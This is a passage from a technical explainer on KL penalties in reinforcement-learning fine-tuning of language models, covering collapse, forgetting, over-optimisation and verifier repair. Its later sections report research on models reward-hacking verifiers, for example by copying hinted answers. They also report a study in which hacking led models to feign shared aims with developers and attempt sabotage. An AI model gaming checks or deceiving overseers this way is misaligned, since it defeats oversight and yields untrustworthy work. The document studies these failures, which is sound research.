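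Shah and colleagues' results for asynchronous training, in which the responses come from older versions of the policy, are better evidence for having a penalty at all. They trained Qwen3-4B on Countdown, the arithmetic game, at asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20, with β = 0.005. Training was unstable without a penalty but stable with either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern on mathematics at level 10.

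None of the penalties has an unbiased gradient here, so they can't have helped by providing one. They may have helped by slowing changes to the policy, which keeps old responses closer to what the current policy would generate.

### Ablations that point in different directions

Ivison and colleagues considered a small KL penalty for TMax, where runs often collapsed after about 300 steps. The first version of their paper reports that the penalty made collapse less severe but lowered reward overall. It gives no figures, so readers can't judge the size of either effect. Lambert reports the same trade-off in his lecture, but he co-wrote the paper, so this isn't independent confirmation. The final recipe uses no KL penalty (β = 0).

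Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025) recommend the opposite in *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*. They used GRPO to train Qwen2-VL models to answer questions about videos of rooms, such as how far apart two objects are. They report that training easily collapsed without a KL penalty, and that a penalty with β = 0.0001 was enough to prevent this.

That value is surprisingly small. If the policy makes a response 1,000 times as likely as the reference does, the penalty is only 0.0007. This would barely affect the KL-optimal policy, so any benefit must come from the way training unfolds. The published evidence is a plot of a single reward, for following the required format, with and without the penalty. Without repeated runs, the difference could be due to chance. Liao and colleagues also suggest that the nature of their task may be the cause.

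The experiments are easier to reconcile if the penalty mainly counteracts instability. It then helps when a run would otherwise break down, as in Shah and colleagues' asynchronous tests, and lowers reward somewhat when the run is already stable, as in their test with short programs. The TMax result shows both effects. On this reading, a developer can reasonably start without a penalty if the samples are fresh, but should include a small penalty or control the staleness directly if they are stale.

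### Can the penalty rescue a collapsed policy?

The penalty can fail to bring the policy back as it moves away. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show why in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. They study a scoring rule like Goldberg's, with zero for "I don't know".

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs 3, a refusal earns 0, and the model is right on half of all questions. Answering everything earns −1 on average, so refusing everything is better. A model that could decide separately for each question would keep answering those it gets right more than 75% of the time. But if a shared parameter controls all the decisions, training the model to refuse hard questions also makes it answer fewer easy ones. The average reward rises toward zero as the model stops answering, which looks like progress on a training chart.

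Let s be the probability of answering, v its log-odds, $v_0$ the starting log-odds and m the expected score from answering. For one question, the gradient is

$$s(1-s)\,\big[\,m - \beta\,(v - v_0)\,\big]$$

The second term in the brackets is the penalty's pull back toward the starting model. It does grow as v falls, but the factor s(1 − s) shrinks much faster. For a model that originally answered 88% of questions, the pull changes as follows:

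| Current answer rate | Pull of the usual KL penalty | Pull of KL from reference to policy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50β | 0.38β |
| 10% | 0.38β | 0.78β |
| 1% | 0.065β | 0.87β |
| 0.01% | 0.0011β | 0.88β |

By the time the model answers only one question in 10,000 correctly, the usual KL penalty has almost no effect. The reward gradient has shrunk too, so the policy can stay collapsed for a very long time. Che and colleagues prove that it can eventually escape, but extremely late.

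In tests, the scoring rule took no more than ten updates to stop a 1.5-billion-parameter model from answering questions it could still solve. A single run at 7 billion parameters also showed the late escape. The theorem for full responses does not cover an ordinary transformer, which uses the same parameters to decide whether to answer and what to write, so the experiments are the main evidence that real models can behave this way.

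Their remedy is to train the model to always answer and state its confidence, rewarding accurate confidence as well as correct answers. The developer withholds low-confidence answers only after training, so the model never learns to refuse.

The last column of the table applies to GRPO because k3 in the loss has, on average, the same gradient as the KL divergence from reference to policy. In theory, k3 still pulls the policy toward the reference after the collapse, but in practice almost all of that pull comes from rare samples. At an answer rate of 0.01%, the policy answers once in 10,000 responses, and k3 gives that answer a weight of about −8,800. Many training programs limit the size of each update (Ivison and colleagues cap the gradient's norm at 1), which would remove most of the effect.

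With a group baseline, putting k1 in the reward can fail for a simpler reason. If all eight responses in a group are the same refusal, they receive the same penalty, and subtracting the group average cancels it. Returning to an earlier checkpoint is probably a more reliable way to recover than waiting for either penalty to work.

### Staying close without a penalty

On-policy training tends to keep a policy near its starting point even at β = 0. Lambert summarises the main evidence, *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2026), which found that models trained with RL retained more of their earlier abilities than models trained with SFT to the same performance on a new task. Many policies can solve the new task, and RL tended to find ones with a small KL divergence from the starting model.

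The earlier policy that answers the train question in two correct formats shows how this can happen. In the ideal case, RL keeps both formats in their original proportions. Now suppose that every demonstration in an SFT dataset says "5:25 pm". Both methods can reach 99% accuracy:

| Policy | "17:25" | "5:25 pm" | Wrong | KL from starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 10% | 40% | 0 |
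| After RL | 82.5% | 16.5% | 1% | 1.2 |
| After SFT | 1% | 98% | 1% | 3.2 |

The last column measures KL in the same direction as *RL's Razor*, from the starting policy to the trained one. SFT moved the policy much further for the same accuracy because the demonstrations favoured a format the model rarely used.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that this divergence, measured only on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting between runs of a small image-classification network (R² = 0.96). The fit was looser for language models. They also found that RL's advantage came entirely from training on the policy's own responses, not from lowering the probability of bad ones.

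In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen and colleagues similarly traced RL's lower forgetting to on-policy data rather than the KL penalty. The expectation that RL would forget more because reverse KL is mode-seeking again assumes a policy with a single peak. Chen and colleagues model the policy as a mixture of two parts, one for earlier knowledge and one for the new task, so RL can move the second toward the new task without changing the first.

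Shah and colleagues' measurements suggest that closeness to the reference alone is a poor guide to how well a model generalises. The policy trained with k3 in the loss stayed closer to the reference by nearly the same measure, yet it did worse on college science than the one trained with k1 in the reward. This result doesn't directly conflict with the finding on the loss of old abilities, because it concerns performance on untrained subjects after a fairly short run.

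A correlation also can't show that reducing the divergence with a penalty would prevent forgetting. In the InstructGPT experiments, raising β never fully restored the lost reading-comprehension scores.

### Drift from the sampling policy

The newest recipes focus more on a different kind of drift, the gap between the policy that generated the responses and the policy being updated. Lambert says this gap, rather than distance from the starting model, is now the main cause of failure in training with tools.

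One source of the gap is asynchronous generation, which produces stale responses. A long response may even begin under one version of the policy and finish under another. Another source is the numerical mismatch between the generating and training programs. Ivison and colleagues greatly reduced this mismatch for Qwen 3.5 by using higher precision in the final layer, while Qwen 3 showed little mismatch even without that change. In long interactions, instability increased after ten turns, and it did not appear in pilot runs with fewer than five.

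Small differences add up over a long response. If the training program assigns each token a log-probability that is 0.001 higher, the ratio for one token is 1.001, but the ratio for a 10,000-token response is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO), a 2025 method from the Qwen team, deals with this by averaging the log-ratios over the response before clipping:

$$s_i = \exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}\Big)$$

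In this example, $s_i$ is 1.001. GSPO keeps or clips the whole response, which is also the unit a verifier rewards.

Divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), which Ivison and colleagues used for TMax, still works token by token but measures distance differently. PPO's ratio is misleading for rare tokens, because a tiny change in probability can produce a large ratio. DPPO instead uses total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. To reduce computation, it groups all tokens except the sampled one into a single outcome, so the total variation is the absolute change in the sampled token's probability.

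If that change exceeds a threshold and the update would increase it, DPPO masks the token, which means that the token contributes nothing to the update. With PPO's usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2 and TMax's threshold of 0.1, the two rules can disagree completely:

| Change in probability | Ratio | PPO | Absolute change | DPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% → 0.3% | 3 | blocks further increase | 0.002 | allows it |
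| 95% → 80% | 0.84 | allows further decrease | 0.15 | blocks it |

The first change hardly affects what the policy writes, while the second affects 15% of its choices at that point. Ivison and colleagues report that DPPO seemed to limit collapse compared with GRPO, and that groups of 32 responses were more stable than groups of 8. Lambert describes similar masks in GLM-5 and Kimi K3. GLM-5's is called IcePop, and Kimi K3's drops tokens whose log-ratio falls outside a set interval.

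A mask can stop an update from pushing a token's probability further away, but it doesn't move it back. Like PPO's clipping, it also does little to limit drift over a whole run, so limiting that drift still requires keeping a reference model or stopping the run early.

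## Does staying close to the reference model prevent reward hacking?

Staying close to the reference model makes some kinds of reward hacking rarer, but it doesn't prevent it in general. Reward hacking means earning a high measured reward in a way that fails the intended task, such as writing a program that passes its tests but doesn't work. It can lead to over-optimisation, in which the measured reward keeps rising while true quality falls. The KL penalty limits how often the policy can do things that the reference model rarely does, so it gives little protection when the reference model already hacks fairly often, or when there are rare but enormous errors in the reward.

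### How over-optimisation grows with drift

To observe over-optimisation, researchers have to know the true quality of responses throughout training, but collecting that many human ratings costs too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 comparisons generated by the gold model. They then optimised against a proxy with PPO or best-of-n sampling and scored the results with the gold model.

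The gold score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these curves fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}} = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. If a = 1 and b = 0.4, for example, the gold score on the PPO curve rises from 1.52 at 5 nats to a peak of 1.79 at 20 nats, then falls to 0.79 at 100 nats. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

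Larger proxies and more comparisons led to higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. PPO reached a similar result to best-of-n at a far higher KL divergence, so a safe divergence for one method may be too high or too low for another.

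Gao and colleagues left the KL penalty out of most of their PPO runs and tested it separately. At a given divergence, the penalised runs had higher proxy scores but no measurable gain in gold score. The penalty made the gold score level off at a smaller divergence, much like stopping the run early. This can keep a run from going past the gold score's peak, but the developer has to know where the peak is, and the proxy score doesn't show it. Gao and colleagues warn that their result on the penalty may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

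Independent, normally distributed error in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus an error of this kind. If the gold score and the error have equal variance, half of any rise in the proxy score is real and half is error, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls. The proxies' errors must therefore have had some other structure, such as being larger on responses unlike those in the training comparisons.

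DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it also over-optimises. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score and found that the PPO formula fitted DPO-style methods well, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve. One suspected cause of over-optimisation was that policies learn to write longer responses because annotators often prefer them. Correcting the objective for length changed the trade-off between drift and win rate, but did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

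### How much drift the data can support

More comparisons should make a larger divergence safe, but Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how much larger. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their simplified model, the true rewards of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A dataset holds M comparisons, and each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. If K is the KL budget, the largest average divergence that the developer allows, then no policy can improve on the reference's true reward by more than

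$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The two terms come from separate limits. A policy that stays within K nats of the reference can raise the average of a normally distributed reward by at most σ√(2K). The M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The data contains no information about the rest, so the policy can at most pick the best of those 2pM. The expected maximum of that many normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

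If pM is 1,000, the data supports a budget of about 7.6 nats and a gain of up to 3.9σ. Ten times as many comparisons support about 9.9 nats and a gain of up to 4.5σ, so a developer who collects them should allow only about 2.3 more nats of drift.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, using up to 300,000 comparisons on 1,000 prompts. The predicted relationship explained 97% to 99% of the variation and fitted better than growth in proportion to M or to its square root. But the experiments again used a reward model in place of people, and they optimised by best-of-n or by reweighting samples, which avoids the instabilities of PPO. The experiments still support the rule better than the proof does, because the theory assumes that comparing two responses reveals nothing about a third, whereas developers train reward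 models to generalise.

### What a KL budget allows

A KL budget restricts the average divergence, so a policy can spend all of it on one kind of bad response. Suppose the reference hacks in a share a of its responses and the policy in a share q. If the policy changes nothing else, its divergence is

$$q\log\frac{q}{a} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-a}$$

No policy that hacks this often can have a smaller one. The table gives the highest possible hacking rate when the reference hacks once in 10,000 responses:

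| KL budget (nats) | Highest hacking rate |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 15.5% |
| 5 | 62% |
| 10 | 100% |

If the reference model hacks in 1 of 10,000 responses, a policy that always hacks can have a KL divergence from it of only −ln(1/10,000) = 9.2 nats. Many useful policies diverge further from the reference than that. If the reference hacks in 1% of responses, the policy needs just 4.6 nats to hack every time.

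These are the worst cases within the budget. The policy's behaviour depends on whether hacking earns more reward than the alternatives. Developers usually set β rather than a budget, and a small change in β can greatly change how often the policy hacks. Suppose a hack earns 1 point more than any other response. The KL-optimal policy multiplies the odds of hacking by exp(1/β), so if the reference model hacks once in 10,000 responses, the policy hacks 1.5% of the time at β = 0.2 and 69% of the time at β = 0.1.

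### Rare but enormous errors

The σ√(2K) limit applies to a reward model's errors as well as to true rewards if the errors are roughly normal under the reference policy. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, a policy with a divergence of 2 nats can gain at most 1 point of undeserved reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this limit disappears if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of large errors falls more slowly than exponentially with their size.

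For example, suppose the reward is too high by more than t points in a share 1/t² of the reference's responses. A policy can single out those responses and otherwise behave like the reference:

| Size of error, t | Share under the reference | Share under the policy | Undeserved reward, at least | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 10 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1% | 100 | 0.13 |
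| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.02 |

With each row, the average reward rises tenfold while the divergence shrinks. In the last row, 99.9% of responses are ordinary, so the policy is hardly any better than the reference, despite its huge reward. Increasing β doesn't help, because the reward can always outgrow the penalty. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

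Catastrophic Goodhart also proves that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, loosening the penalty makes the optimal policy better without limit. Its searches for extreme scores in existing reward models gave results consistent with light tails. The failure it describes under heavy-tailed errors is therefore more a warning about possible future rewards than an explanation of current failures. Light tails are not enough for safety, though, because errors can still depend on quality, as the falling gold scores suggest.

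### When the reference is only an imitator

The KL penalty is often meant to keep the policy close to what a trusted person would do. But the reference is a model that predicts what people would do, and its predictions may be poor in situations its training data didn't cover. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) examine this problem in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*.

An ideal Bayesian imitator assigns probabilities to many hypotheses about how the demonstrator behaves, with higher probabilities for simple ones that fit the data. In an unprecedented situation, the data can't rule out that the demonstrator would do something simple and strange, such as repeat one phrase forever. If the imitator gives this hypothesis a probability of one in 1,000, a policy that adopts the behaviour has a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, whether it repeats the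 phrase for 100 tokens or 100,000. After a few repetitions, the imitator also assigns a high probability to more of them, so continuing adds almost nothing to the penalty.

If the strange behaviour earns a high reward, a capable policy could therefore bring about an unusual situation and then exploit the reward with little further KL penalty. Cohen and colleagues say that today's systems are too weak to show exactly this failure, but they fine-tuned a language model and found evidence that the theory may be relevant in practice. The argument also assumes that the imitator is close to Bayesian, and a neural network may behave quite differently in unfamiliar situations. Still, a low KL divergence shows only that the behaviour is plausible under the imitator's predictions, and the demonstrator might never have done it.

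### A penalty that grows faster

The chi-squared penalty, which appeared earlier as a modification of DPO, penalises behaviour that is rare under the reference model much more heavily than the KL penalty does. When the reference hacks once in 10,000 responses, a policy that hacks 15.5% of the time has a KL divergence of 1 but a chi-squared divergence of about 240. A chi-squared budget of 1 allows a hacking rate of only 1%. The two divergences have different scales, so a fair comparison has to tune each penalty separately, but with both budgets set to 1, the KL budget is clearly looser.

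Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025), in *Correlated Proxies*, connect this divergence to true reward. Rescale the proxy and true rewards so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference, and let c be the (positive) correlation between them. Then

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{c}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-c^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The square root is the most that the uncorrelated part of the proxy can contribute to the proxy gain. If c = 0.8, the proxy gain is 1 and the chi-squared divergence is 1, the true reward rises by at least 0.5. With the same proxy gain but a divergence of 4, the bound is −0.25, so the true reward might have fallen.

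For tasks with many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues penalise divergence in the situations and actions the policy reaches, because a small change in one action can lead to very different situations later. They report that this prevented reward hacking better than the usual KL penalty in four settings, including RLHF. The guarantee is hard to use in practice because calculating it requires the proxy reward's correlation with a true reward that the developer can't observe. The proxy can also correlate highly with the true reward on ordinary responses and still make a few severe errors, so the bound weakens as the policy moves further from the reference model.

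### Can a policy exploit a verifier?

A verifier that returns 1 or 0 can be wrong by at most 1, and many verifiers are exact on the property they check. This fits Lambert's view in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* that verifiable rewards are much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models. But his lecture gives no measurements of reward hacking with and without a KL penalty, and its summary of practice in 2026 includes no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

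Models can also exploit gaps in verifiers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) describes work by Helff and colleagues on tasks where a model must infer a general rule from labelled examples. Models trained with RLVR often listed each example's label instead of inferring the rule. The verifier accepted these responses because it only checked whether the labels were right. The paper also cites Khalifa and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning can amplify hacks a model learned in earlier fine-tuning.

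Such gaps matter most on hard problems, because the KL-optimal policy keeps the reference's ratio between correct answers and hacks. Suppose the reference solves a problem correctly in 20% of attempts and hacks the verifier in 1%. For a very small β, the optimal policy is correct 95% of the time and hacks 5%. If the reference is correct in only 0.01% of attempts on a harder problem and still hacks in 1%, the optimal policy hacks 99% of the time. A weak verifier may therefore ruin training on problems the model rarely solves, even if it does little harm on easier ones.

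### When reward rises and correctness falls

At this exact optimum, correctness never falls below the reference's level on any prompt that the reference sometimes solves. But in actual training it can. Moya and colleagues study a verifier that accepts every correct response and also some wrong ones, which they call hacks. Let p be the share of responses that the verifier accepts, and h the share of accepted responses that are hacks. The share of correct responses is then p(1 − h), and it falls when

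$$p\,\dot h > (1-h)\,\dot p$$

where a dot means the rate of change during training. The left side is the correctness lost as hacks replace correct answers, and the right side is the correctness gained as the verifier accepts more responses. If acceptance rises from 60% to 70% while the hacked share rises from 30% to 45%, correctness falls from 42% to 38.5%. The reward chart shows only the improvement from 60% to 70%.

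Two effects determine whether hacks become a larger share of accepted responses. First, hacks contribute to each update in proportion to that share, so a common hack tends to become more common. Second, hacks and correct responses can have features in common, so an update that favours correct responses over rejected ones also affects hacks. It may favour hacks even more, for example if both follow the required format and hacks are simpler to write, but it can also reduce hacking.

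Suppose a simplified policy chooses among one correct response, one hack and one rejected response, each with its own adjustable score. The hack's share grows whenever it is more common than the correct response. The same rich-get-richer effect makes a policy favour one correct format over another.

Moya and colleagues also tested this on a language model. Qwen2-0.5B had to replace six digits according to a rule and write the resulting 12 digits, but the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt contained a hint with the right last two digits and a wrong beginning, so copying it earned full reward. They first used SFT to teach the model to give correct, hacked and rejected responses. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the share of responses the verifier accepted had risen from 69.5% to 99.4%, and the share that were correct had fallen from 30.5% to 2.2%, averaged over five runs.

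This experiment shows that a verifier reward can destroy an ability the model already has. It provides little evidence about how often that happens in practice, because the researchers built the flaw into the verifier, pointed to it in every prompt and trained the model to use it. They also used no KL penalty.

### Why the penalty can't choose the right direction

For exact gradient training that starts at the reference, Moya and colleagues prove that the KL divergence never exceeds (1 − p₀)/β, where p₀ is the initial acceptance rate. A standard inequality then limits the change in the probability of hacking to √(KL/2). With the language model's initial acceptance rate of 69.5%, a penalty of β = 1 would keep the divergence below 0.31 nats, so hacks could rise from 39% of responses to at most 78%. At β = 0.1, the limit on the change exceeds 100 percentage points, so it does not restrict the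 hacking rate.

Both limits restrict the size of the change, whether it makes hacks or correct answers more likely. In this example, the penalty is slightly smaller for hacking than for answering correctly. If the starting rates were the same on every prompt, a policy that always copied the hint would have a divergence of −ln 0.39, or 0.94 nats. A policy that always answered correctly would have a divergence of 1.19 nats, because the starting model answered correctly less often than it hacked.

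The penalty would still have helped if training had reached the exact optimum. For a small β, the optimal policy would keep the original ratio of hacks to correct answers, so it would be correct about 44% of the time instead of 2.2%. But the penalty would also discourage any improvement in that ratio.

Moya and colleagues prove that this limitation applies to every method that uses only the verifier's feedback. Two versions of a task can have the same verifier, even though the correct responses in one are the hacks in the other. If the verifier accepts both kinds of response, both versions can produce the same training record of prompts, responses, rewards and updates. A method that uses only this record must make the same changes in both, so reducing hacks in one version reduces correct responses in the other. A KL penalty doesn't help, because the reference policy is also the same in both.

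The proof rules out a guarantee that covers every possible task, but a method can still work on a particular one. A reviewer who sees a program return memorised answers to its tests can tell that this is almost certainly not the intended solution, because the reviewer knows things about the task that the verifier's verdicts don't contain. A reference model that almost never hacks can also protect the policy, as long as the policy's divergence from it stays small.

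### What audits add

An audit shows whether an accepted response is actually correct, which distinguishes the two versions of the task. Moya and colleagues use audits to estimate which change in the parameters makes hacks more likely, then move the parameters in the opposite direction. Their main method first removes the part of this correction that would change the acceptance rate. Since every accepted response is either correct or a hack, the remaining correction must raise the rate of correct responses by as much as it lowers the rate of hacks.

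They tested this projected correction and a simpler one that skips the removal step. These are the results on new prompts, averaged over five runs:

| Training | Accepted | Correct | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| GRPO, simple correction, all accepted responses audited | 99.7% | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| GRPO, projected correction, all accepted responses audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
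| GRPO, simple correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 96.1% | 3.4% |
| GRPO, projected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

The projected correction learned faster, with 85.0% correct after five rounds against 65.6% for the simpler one, but it had no advantage by the end. The correctness labels matter much more than the details of the correction. Auditing a quarter of accepted responses took only 72 audits per run on average.

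Real tasks would need far more audits. A TMax run uses 256 responses per update for 500 updates. If half of them pass, auditing a quarter of the passing responses means 16,000 audits of long terminal sessions. A language model could do the audits, but it would make mistakes, and a policy might learn to exploit them.

### Repairing the verifier

Developers can instead fix the verifier before training, as Ivison and colleagues did for TMax. The table shows what GPT-5.6 Sol found in their 14,601 generated tasks and how many it repaired:

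| Main problem | Tasks | Share | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier too weak | 11,160 | 76.4% | 10,990 |
| Answer or tests visible to the agent | 1,592 | 10.9% | 1,018 |
| Instructions contradict the verifier | 441 | 3.0% | 432 |
| Other problems | 283 | 1.9% | 0 |
| None found | 1,125 | 7.7% | not needed |

They dropped the tasks that remained unrepaired. For Qwen 3.5 9B, the gain from repair on Terminal-Bench 2.1, from 27.3% to 29.6%, could easily be chance, since the standard errors are 1.4 and 1.8 points. The evidence is stronger on the easier Terminal-Bench Lite, where the score rose from 59.8% to 65.6%, a gap of about twice its standard error.

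Ivison and colleagues think the repairs helped because the model had fewer shortcuts. That is plausible, but the same step also removed leaked answers, corrected contradictory instructions and discarded over 1,000 tasks, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of stronger verifiers alone. The judgements about the tasks also came from a model, which didn't classify them again after the repairs.

The results on the unrepaired tasks partly support Lambert's view. The model started at 20.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, so about three-quarters of the total gain appeared even when most verifiers were supposedly too weak. A policy may not find a weak verifier's flaw, and if it usually solves the task as intended, it still learns something useful. The TMax runs had no KL penalty, so the penalty can't explain why weak verifiers did so little damage.

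### When hacking changes other behaviour

Reward hacking can also affect what a model does outside the training task. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to hack, through extra training documents or the prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding environments that Anthropic uses in production. The model learned to hack, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share its developers' aims. As a coding agent, it sometimes attempted sabotage.

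RLHF with ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved in agent tasks. The paper reports three effective remedies, none of which is a KL penalty: preventing the hacking, making the RLHF safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable in this setting. With the third remedy, the model still hacks, but the hacking no longer leads to wider misbehaviour.

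A KL penalty may not be a good substitute. Teaching a model about hacks before reinforcement learning makes them more likely under the reference policy, which reduces the penalty for using them. As with InstructGPT, the penalty would also act directly only on responses to the training prompts, which here were coding tasks.
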